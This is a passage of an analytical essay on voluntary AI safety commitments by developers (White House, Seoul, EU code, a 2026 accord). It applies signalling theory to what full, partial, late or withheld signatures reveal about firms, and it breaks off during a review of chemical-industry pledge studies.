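# What selective and partial endorsement of voluntary AI commitments reveals about firms

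## What the White House, Seoul and EU commitments ask, and how a firm can sign only part

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises that AI developers choose to make to governments about how they will test, secure and release their models. The practice took hold in July 2023, when seven American companies made eight promises to the White House. Britain and South Korea gathered a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the European Union published a code of practice in July 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord.

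Some companies signed every set of commitments a government offered them. Others practised selective endorsement, signing one set and staying out of another. Elon Musk's company xAI chose partial endorsement, signing one chapter of the European code and leaving out the other two. A few companies refused outright, and some later dropped or rewrote what they had promised. Most of these choices are public, but how much anyone can infer from a signature about how seriously a company takes safety depends partly on what the company has bound itself to do. The four texts differ more on this than their similar vocabulary suggests.

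### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight promises under product safety (numbers 1 and 2 below), system security (3 and 4) and public trust (5 to 8). Each company promised to:

1. attack its own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, with both staff and outsiders, looking at chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hacking, and the model's capacity to control other systems;
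2. share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, to show that a sound or image came from AI;
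6. report publicly what its models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

Most of these commitments describe an activity rather than a result, so a company that red-teams a model has kept the first one whatever it then does with the findings. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI commentary on the July 2023 announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted that nothing in the text explicitly connects red-team results to the decision to release a model. They also noted that the companies had agreed to release weights "only when intended", with no criteria for deciding when to do so. Meta was then publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most other signatories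 were not. All seven companies could sign despite disagreeing about open models because the text did not resolve that disagreement.

The wording is loose in other places too. The seventh promise, for example, commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is unclear what would count as failing to do so. Wang and colleagues found that the text had no criteria for deciding whether a company had complied, so they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. They also point out that only the sixth promise obliges a company to publish anything. A signatory could keep the other seven without outsiders knowing.

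Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, after the launch of Apple Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet: Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) presented Apple's signature as further proof that the commitments were "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

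The White House changed which models the promises covered between the first round, in July, and the second, in September. The July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Taken literally, a company whose next model fell short of GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version covers any model stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is a tighter promise for companies behind the leaders, as most of the September signatories were. The same text still had very different implications for different companies. Wang and colleagues observe that a promise to guard model weights fits badly at a company that largely does not develop models.

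The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance, and a company that breaks the commitments faces no penalty. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text lists eight "current best practices", which match the eight White House promises in the same order. A company that had already made the White House promises took on almost nothing new by agreeing to this part.

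The new element was the safety framework, a document in which a company publishes how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it, and explains how it will keep the risk below them, such as by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights. It also states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. The signatories made their strongest promise on this last point, and the 2023 White House list has no close equivalent. They agreed to go on developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could achieve that.

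The promise is only as strong as the threshold, though, and each company sets its own. The commitments include some safeguards against an empty promise. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they arrived at their thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could still set its threshold so high that it never has to stop, but it has to make the threshold public, so outsiders can see it and compare it with a competitor's.

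The signatories also kept some discretion. Their approaches "may evolve in the future" if they announce and explain the changes. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home government.

Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had also signed in Washington. The other seven were xAI, the French company Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. All 16 agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This gave outsiders a date on which to check, which nothing in the 2023 list had done. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British government's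 page for the text, shows that the government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, days before the summit opened. The usual count since then is 20.

### The EU code of 2025

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to help companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) and took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that adhering to the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider has these duties whether or not it signs the code, and by signing it chooses how to show that it is meeting them.

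The code has three separately written chapters, which correspond to two articles of the Act. The European Commission describes them as follows in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Chapter | Whom it addresses | Article of the AI Act | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | 53 | A standard form for documenting a model |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | 53 | Practical measures for the copyright policy that the Act requires |
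| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | 55 | Practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models, which only a small number of companies provide. For these companies, the code's third chapter covers much of what the Seoul commitments cover. A company that signed in Seoul could later neglect its safety framework without breaking any law, but a provider that neglects the risks of its most advanced models in Europe violates Article 55, whether or not it signed the code.

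To join, a company only has to have someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, sign a form and email it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for these models. In its published answers about signing, the Commission set no deadline but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. It also said that if a company had not carried out every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment. The office would regard the company as acting in good faith and work with it.

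### Opting out of a chapter, and leaving

A company can leave out whole chapters of the code. The European Commission attaches one direct consequence, which is that the company loses the easier way to prove compliance for the chapters it left out. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

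The Commission explains those other means most clearly in its advice to companies that sign none of the code. These companies have to tell the AI Office which measures they have taken, and the Commission expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. The AI Office may also ask them more often for information and for access to evaluate their models, because it will understand less about what they are doing. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code.

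Opting out therefore does not exempt a company from the law. A company that skips the copyright chapter must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It gives up some convenience and some of the regulator's trust, but it can comply in its own way without endorsing the experts' view of compliance. A company might want that freedom because it means to do less than the code requires, or because it already has a system that it considers just as good, and the form looks the same either way.

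Not every missing chapter reflects a decision of this kind. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for a company that neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to. If such a company signs it anyway, the Commission expects it to name the models it will apply the measures to. A small developer in this position that doesn't sign the chapter reveals nothing about its attitude to danger, because Article 55 did not apply to it.

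A signatory may also withdraw from the code at any time. The Commission's one-sentence answer on withdrawal sets no notice period and no requirement to give reasons. A company that withdraws still has its duties under the Act, so it is in the same position as one that never signed. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version if the text changes, so a company can also leave more quietly by not signing the update.

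A company can sign the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul commitments only as a whole. Neither set has separate chapters to choose from, a procedure for leaving or a penalty for a company that ignores it. Companies can still commit in part, but outsiders have trouble seeing when they do. Wang and colleagues list what a company can do when a measure is voluntary: stay out, claim to take part while implementing nothing, implement some of it, or implement it in a way that nobody can verify. Suppose a company in 2023 was happy to red-team its models but did not intend to share what it found with competitors. It had to sign all eight White House promises or none, and if it signed, it appeared on the same list as companies that intended to keep every promise. Under the EU code, a company with a comparable objection to one chapter can leave that chapter out, and the Commission publishes the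 fact.

### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of September 2026 is the shortest of the four texts and took the least time to produce. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relays reporting by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who later signed it, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft before the companies agreed to the accord at a White House lunch the following week. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the people who signed beside Trump: the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

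The text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). First, a company is to have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. Second, a team inside the company has the authority to do the monitoring. Third, an "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, a committee of the company's board of directors reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors. The scheme is borrowed in outline from the way companies audit their finances. Press accounts of the text mention no risk that a company must regard as intolerable and no circumstances in which it must hold back a model, so on this point the accord appears weaker than the Seoul commitments. Rugaber and colleagues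 note that the companies were already doing some of these things in some form, or had promised to.

The press uses two names for the accord. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, under its official name, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Stan and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, both use. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump prefers the term, and on the day of the signing he ordered the federal government to use it in place of "AI". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball's account for an association of privacy professionals, calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes the same meeting, the same six companies and the same four-point plan, so both names refer to one document.

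Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed. Rugaber and colleagues quote a sentence from it allowing that it might one day be sensible to turn the four steps into law. A timetable followed on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed to set up their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Still, outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, which is a clearer check than most of the 2023 promises allowed.

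### Five choices

Under these rules a company can respond to a set of commitments in five ways that an observer has reason to keep apart.

A company can sign the EU code in full, which means accepting every chapter that applies to it when it could have accepted fewer. The three other texts allowed only a full signature, so signing them reveals less about which promises the company wanted to make.

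It can sign in part, which only the EU code formally allows.

A company can refuse to sign, but only if it had the chance, which is not always easy to establish. Any provider may sign the EU code, so a company that hasn't signed may object to the code or may not have completed the form yet. The White House texts grew out of talks with particular companies, so a company may be absent because nobody approached it. Microsoft and Amazon are clearer cases, because Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch in September 2026 and neither company signed.

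A firm can sign late, as Apple did when it joined the White House commitments a year after the first seven companies. For the EU code, the natural date to measure lateness from is 1 August 2025, the day before the law began to apply. A late signatory may have given in to pressure, changed its mind, or only just built a product to which the promises applied. It may also have signed something slightly different, like the eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 under a new definition of the models covered.

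A company can also withdraw. It leaves the EU code by taking back its signature, and its name can then come off a public list. The other three texts have no exit procedure, so a company that wants to leave has to announce that it is leaving, quietly stop complying, or rewrite its own policies until little remains of the promise. Such rewriting is hard to classify under the Seoul commitments, because they let a company revise its approach as long as it publicly explains why. Whether a revised safety framework counts as a withdrawal depends on what the company removed, and above all on whether it still commits to stop when it cannot keep a risk below its own threshold.

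## What signalling theory says a signature, a refusal or a partial signature can reveal

A company that signs, refuses or withdraws knows how much it would give up for safety, which outsiders would like to know. Economists call a hidden trait like this the company's type, and signalling theory is the study of when outsiders can infer a type from an act. It goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about how employers choose among applicants whose work they have not yet seen. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which later awarded Spence a share of the economics prize for this work, credited him in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) with showing that people with private information may have reason to take "observable and costly actions" to convey it credibly.

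### Spence's condition

In Spence's example, an employer faces two groups of applicants and cannot tell them apart. One group produces work worth 1 and the other produces work worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which in this example makes nobody more productive. Getting y units of education takes a less productive person y in money, time and effort, and a more productive person half as much.

Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises anyone's wage by 1. Less productive applicants face a cost of y*, so they don't get the education if y* is above 1. More productive applicants face a cost of y*/2, so they get it if y* is below 2. With any standard between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants reach it, so the employer guesses everyone's productivity correctly and has no reason to change the rule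 later. Economists call this a separating outcome.

Education works as a signal because it is harder for the less productive group to obtain. If it were equally hard for both groups and brought them the same reward, both would make the same choice, and education would not distinguish them, however hard it was to obtain.

Spence also describes pooling outcomes, in which everyone acts alike. Suppose the employer assumes that people without the education are unproductive and that people with it are an ordinary mix. If the education is cheap enough, everyone buys it to avoid looking unproductive, and the employer learns nothing. This can happen even when education costs both groups the same. It can also last, because nobody applies without the education and the employer therefore never sees evidence against its assumption about such people. A pledge that every invited company signs may be a pooling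 outcome. The companies may all sign because they think a refusal would look bad, and as long as none of them refuses, nobody can find out whether a refusal is really a bad sign.

Even when costs differ in the right way, signalling can fail because no suitable signal is available. If schools in Spence's example sold education only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish productive workers from the rest, and three would cost everyone more than the raise was worth. The 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments each came as a single block, and a government would need some luck to choose a size that separates careful companies from careless ones. The EU code gives companies more ways to differ because they can sign individual chapters.

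Spence had in mind job applicants who are numerous and look for work too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers are few and repeatedly make promises to the same governments, so a developer that breaks one promise has to make the next one to people who remember. Reputation can therefore help make promises credible, as unequal costs do for signals in Spence's job market, provided that somebody notices the breach.

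Companies may also act differently because they stand to gain different amounts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain that a signal can distinguish two types when they differ in either its cost or its benefit, even if the other is the same for both. A signature might be worth more to a company that expects to deal with European regulators for decades than to one that hopes to sell itself next year. If only the first company signed, an outsider would learn about its plans, and only indirectly about its caution.

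### The costs of signing, complying and breaking a promise

People who disagree about whether a pledge is costly often have different costs in mind. Signing takes lawyers' time and an executive's attention. Complying takes staff, testing and perhaps weeks of delay before a release. A company that signs and then ignores its promise avoids the cost of complying, but risks fines or damage to its reputation if it is caught.

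Some invented numbers help to distinguish these. Suppose any company, careful or careless, gains 10 if outsiders believe it is careful. Signing costs 1. Complying costs a careful company 4, because it already does most of the testing, and a careless company 12. The table gives each company's net gain if outsiders take a signature at face value and nobody penalises a breach.

| Company | Stays out | Signs and complies | Signs and ignores the promise |
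|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Careless | 0 | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If an inspector ensures that signatories comply, the last column no longer applies. The careful company signs and the careless one doesn't, so outsiders can infer care from a signature. If nobody checks, both companies sign and outsiders learn nothing. The careless company will then stay out only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 9. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 90, which is nine times what the company hopes to gain from a good name.

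Even the careful company would save money by ignoring its promise, as long as the expected penalty is below 4. It may run the tests anyway because it wanted them for their own sake, but then it would have run them without signing.

The figure of 9 assumes that outsiders believe every signatory, but they would stop once they realised that careless companies were signing too. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and a signature is worth 10 multiplied by the probability outsiders assign to a signatory being careful. With an expected penalty of 6, a careless company breaks even when a signature is worth 7, which requires a probability of 70%. Outsiders' estimate falls to that level when about 43% of careless companies sign. Weak enforcement therefore keeps some careless companies out, and outsiders can trust signatories a little more.

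*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can try to make other states believe them, sinking costs and tying hands, and the distinction fits these costs well. A leader sinks costs by incurring them up front, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that arises later, and only if the leader fails to follow through, as when voters punish a broken promise. The cost of signing a pledge is a sunk cost, and the penalty for a breach ties the company's hands. Careful and careless companies differ most in the cost of complying, but that difference separates them only if something obliges signatories to comply.

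Making a pledge harder to join can therefore make it less credible if nobody checks compliance, because the higher signing cost drives away companies that mean to keep it. At a signing cost of 7, a careful company that means to keep its promise would lose 1 by signing, while a careless company that means to ignore it would still gain 3.

A promise with real penalties can also change a company's conduct without revealing its type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. Suppose a careless company values a good reputation at 15 instead of 10, because it has more to fear from regulators than a careful one does. If an inspector enforces the promise, the careless company gains 2 by signing and complying, so both companies sign. Outsiders can't tell them apart, but both run the tests.

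In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar problem about states by asking how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, and so will match any sunk cost a restrained state takes on. They add that a state's type can change as officials are replaced and ambitions grow (the "type shift" problem), and that a cost that looks large today may be small compared with what the state could gain once it has the technology (the "power shift" problem).

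Both difficulties apply to companies. A signature from 2023 is evidence about the people who ran the company then, and a new owner or chief executive may not share their views. A fine or scandal that would have frightened the company as a start-up may also matter little to it when its next model is worth a hundred times as much.

### When cheap talk carries information

Signing the 2023 White House commitments, which carried no penalties, came close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that can be made at almost no expense to the speaker whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that outsiders should not always ignore such statements.

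In one model of communication, a sender knows some quantity and a receiver has to act on the sender's report. If the two want somewhat different things, the receiver can't rely on a precise report, but may still be able to rely on a vague one that says only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

Suppose, for instance, that companies' carefulness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company wants outsiders to rate it 0.1 higher than it deserves. Companies below 0.3 say they are "working on safety", and those above say they are "serious about safety". Outsiders rate each group at its midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so it doesn't mind which phrase it uses. Companies above 0.3 prefer the higher rating, and those below prefer the lower one because 0.65 is too far above the rating they want. The companies therefore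 sort themselves honestly into two groups, even though either phrase is free to use.

If companies wanted to look better than they are by 0.25 or more, no such line would exist and their words would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel find in general that talk can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.) According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, a fully honest outcome exists when the two sides share interests, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the sender had babbled.

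How much a pledge reveals depends on whether a company would ever want outsiders to think less of it than they might. Most companies presumably want the highest possible rating on whether they take safety seriously, whatever the truth. They would all adopt any wording that earned more trust, and it would then stop earning it. On narrower questions, the interests of companies and outsiders overlap more. A company and a regulator may both want the regulator to know which models the company plans to sell in Europe, or whom to call if something goes wrong with one of them. A company may also want to avoid a reputation it can't live up to, if customers will rely on that reputation and sue when the company falls short. A plain statement that it will not follow some measure can then be believable even though it costs nothing to make.

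### How far one signature should move an observer

Real companies sign or refuse for many reasons, so an outsider can at best estimate how often careful and careless companies would sign. Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a probability that a particular company is careful. Suppose an outsider starts at 50% and thinks that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would sign a pledge. Of 100 careful and 100 careless companies, 95 careful and 80 careless ones would sign, so the chance that a signatory is careful is 95 out of 175, or about 54%. Five careful and 20 careless companies would refuse, so the chance that a refuser is careful is 20%.

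The outsider therefore learns little from a signature but a good deal from a refusal. Averaged over all 200 companies, the outsider's belief must stay at the initial 50%. Because seven out of eight companies sign, a refusal must lower that belief seven times as much as a signature raises it. If hardly any companies signed, a signature would be more informative than a refusal. With signing rates of 20% and 5%, a signature would raise the probability to 80%, while a refusal would lower it only to about 46%.

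These figures don't justify much confidence about refusals, because the refusal rates of 5% and 20% are guesses about rare events, and a handful of refusals is too few to estimate them accurately. If careful companies refused 10% of the time instead of 5%, a refusal would lower the probability that a company is careful to 33%, not 20%, while a signature would still leave it at about 53%. If careful and careless companies refused equally often, a refusal would carry no information about care, however rare it was.

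### Leaving out a chapter

Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can be correlated with one kind of ability but not another, so an employer can use the signal for some jobs but not others. This seriously complicates the case of AI companies, which differ in much more than how careful they are. Some face lawsuits over the books and articles they trained on. Some publish their weights and can't control what happens to a model afterwards. When a company declines a chapter, outsiders learn that signing it would be costly for that company, but not why.

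Suppose half of all companies are careful about safety and, independently of that, half face serious copyright lawsuits. Among companies with lawsuits, 50% of the careful ones and 70% of the careless ones decline a copyright chapter. Among companies without lawsuits, 5% decline it whether they are careful or not. If a company declines, the chance that it faces lawsuits rises from 50% to 92%, while the chance that it is careful falls only from 50% to 42%. An outsider therefore learns much more about litigation than about safety. For the same reason, it would be hasty to judge xAI's attitude to safety from the two chapters it left out.

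Declining the safety chapter should be more revealing, because how hard that chapter is to follow presumably depends more on how careful the company already is. But the business model can also affect the difficulty. A company that publishes its weights might find a measure hard to meet because it can't recall a released model, however thoroughly it tested the model beforehand.

Partial signing also carries some information about candour, because a company that means to follow what it signs has more reason to leave out a demanding chapter than a company that doesn't. Suppose that adding the copyright chapter makes a company's signature worth 3 more, and that the chapter costs 1 to sign and another 6 to follow. A company that expects to follow the chapter would lose 4 by adding it, so it signs only the rest. A company that expects to ignore the chapter would gain 2, so it signs in full.

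*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives one reason contracts have gaps: a party with private information may avoid raising an issue because doing so would reveal that information. A company that knows it will fall short on copyright has a similar reason to sign without opting out, since an opt-out would prompt people to ask what the problem is.

A candid partial signature is better news than a full one only if breaches are hard to detect and the company has signed the chapters that the observer cares most about. If breaches were easy to detect, a bluffer would have to comply with the full code or stay out. In the earlier example, a full signatory has a 54% chance of following the safety chapter if careful signatories keep their promises and careless ones don't. It seems quite possible that a company that signed only that chapter has a higher chance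 of following it, because it has just given up some goodwill to avoid an empty promise.

This holds only if observers don't reward candour too generously. Otherwise, a careless company could decline a chapter it had no use for and appear sincere about the chapters it signed. A company that openly declines the safety chapter because it doesn't want to do the work is no safer than one that signs the chapter and ignores it, though a regulator at least knows to question the company that declined.

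### When silence counts as a confession

A company with respectable reasons for declining could publish them, along with evidence that it is careful in other ways. According to one argument in economics, it would be forced to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of senders who can withhold a fact but can't lie about it back to 1981 work by Grossman and by Milgrom. In such a setting, senders tend to end up disclosing the fact, a process known as unravelling.

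In a simple example, ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, with one company at each score. An auditor has confirmed the scores, and each company decides whether to publish its own. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so companies with scores of 6 or more publish. Outsiders then know that the silent companies have scores from 1 to 5, and assume 3 for each. Companies with scores of 4 and 5 then publish, which lowers the average of the rest to 2. The company with 3 publishes next, then the one with 2, until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders are right to assume that a silent company has the lowest score.

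This doesn't hold for voluntary commitments, mainly because a signature is a promise, which a careless company with a score of 1 can make as easily as a company with a score of 10. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily show that a company is careless. The companies that stay out may well be honest ones with middling scores, which can't afford to comply and aren't willing to pretend they will.

Unravelling also stops early when disclosure is expensive. If publishing a score costs as much as two points of reputation are worth, companies with scores of 5 or less all stay silent, because even the best of them would gain only two points. An observer who assumed the worst about the company with a score of 5 would badly underestimate it. Signing a commitment can cost more than that, for example through legal exposure or new testing.

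Outsiders also have to know that the company had something to reveal and an opportunity to reveal it. A company that the White House never approached had no such opportunity. And all companies have to want a higher rating from the same audience, which isn't obviously true of AI developers. Some investors may see a safety commitment as a promise of delays, and a politician who dislikes European regulation may approve of a company that refuses it. Governments also look for different things. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, distinguishes a domestic arena, where a government wants to prevent harm to its citizens, from an international one, where AI built for one country's security can make others fear for theirs.

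The argument works much better for things that outsiders can check. A Seoul signatory that had no safety framework to show at the February 2025 deadline could not pretend to have one, so outsiders had good reason to think worse of it. If the AI Office doesn't publish the explanations it receives from companies that refuse to sign the EU code, the public may see only a refusal, even if the regulator has seen a detailed account of the company's testing.

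### Applying the theory to AI developers

Two works have applied signalling theory to AI companies at some length, both with reservations about how far it goes. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) looks at all the ways developers can show that their technology and their way of building it are good for society. Rosenstock counts anything visible that a company does or fails to do, whether or not it meant to communicate. An explicit ethical commitment is a signal only if the companies that make it generally behave accordingly.

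Rosenstock is more interested in whether a company can fake a signal than in what the signal costs. A slow gazelle can't convincingly fake the high leap that gazelles make when they see a predator, but a harmless frog can have the same bright colours as a poisonous one. Rosenstock treats cost and resistance to faking as two views of the same thing, since both discourage impostors, and adds that the cost must not be too heavy for honest senders. By this standard, a company can fake a signature on a pledge more easily than a working system for reporting dangerous model behaviour, which outsiders can try for themselves.

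Rosenstock explains how false signals can survive without soon losing their audience. A seller who labels 2 kilograms of rice as 5 is soon found out, but one who shrinks a vaguer unit, such as a "bushel", can get away with it for longer. Much of the wording of the 2023 White House commitments is similarly vague. Companies can also mislead without saying anything false, by publicising a test that their product passed and leaving out a related one that it failed. And they can "launder" a signal through a university or government, so that a statement with a commercial motive looks like part of a shared effort to inform, and an announcement at the White House seems well suited to this.

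Governments can weaken a signal by rewarding it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The benefits that the EU code offers signatories make sense if the aim is to get companies to sign. But they also give companies that don't care about safety a reason to sign, so outsiders can infer less about a company's motives from its signature.

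Rosenstock's most basic objection is to the question of how to make commitments credible. Under that framing, every company wants the benefits of making a promise without the burden of keeping it, and AI work is so complicated that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has kept its word. Nobody can observe intentions either. Even if the executives who write a set of principles mean every word, the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because its conduct depends on incentives they don't control. Rosenstock would rather look for general signs of trustworthiness, including the by-products of ordinary work. This seems right as a warning against reading too much into one signature, but commitments can still be informative, since a specific promise with a date gives outsiders something to check that a company's general character does not.

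The other application is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It applies Fearon's two kinds of cost, and two that later scholars added, to governments and companies working on AI. Patell and Guest point out that the four kinds cover every combination of when the sender incurs the cost and whether its final size depends on what the sender does later. The examples in the table are from CSET.

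| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for a broken promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

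CSET places public commitments to test models under tying hands, which is right only if somebody would notice and punish a failure to test. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something by backing down, but this leaves out sunk costs, which the sender incurs either way. Hiring auditors, as the signatories of the 2026 accord have promised to do, would be closer to an installment cost, since the auditors have to be paid whatever they find. Their fees alone would not separate careful companies from careless ones, but the prospect of a bad report might, if anyone outside the company gets to see it.

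CSET considers two company actions that went beyond public statements: OpenAI's publication of a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. It treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. Spence's condition suggests also asking whether waiting would have cost a careless company more. If a careless developer expected to lose a large market by waiting and Anthropic did not, the delay might show only that Anthropic had less to lose. If both expected the same loss and only Anthropic was willing to bear it, the delay is good evidence that Anthropic cared more about safety.

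CSET itself urges caution about such readings. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A delay that an official sees as a sacrifice may have been a routine product decision. The full report warns that officials can misread a signal if they lack the context to assess a technology, and that several signals from one sender may contradict each other. Openness can also conflict with security, because the details that would best prove a company's care may be ones it shouldn't publish.

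OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was another costly act. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report and once sat on OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said "pacing the frontier" means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Axios added that outsiders had no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time before going ahead with later models, and that market pressure would influence how long their efforts lasted. A pause is harder to fake than a signature, but it is evidence only of what a company would give up under the conditions it faced that month.

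## What studies of corporate pledges and treaty reservations in other fields found

Companies in other industries signed voluntary pledges decades before AI developers did. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Chemical manufacturing is the standard example. American chemical plants and power stations must report much of their pollution, so researchers could compare the emissions of companies that signed pledges with those of companies that didn't.

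These comparisons address both whether the firms that joined already differed from the rest (a selection effect) and whether they behaved differently afterwards. A pledge that changes no firm's behavior can still help identify careful firms if they are more likely to join.

### Pledges that nobody enforced

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to run a programme for reducing waste, for example, but let them decide how much to reduce. Companies assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron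 fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care's members included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size and line of business.

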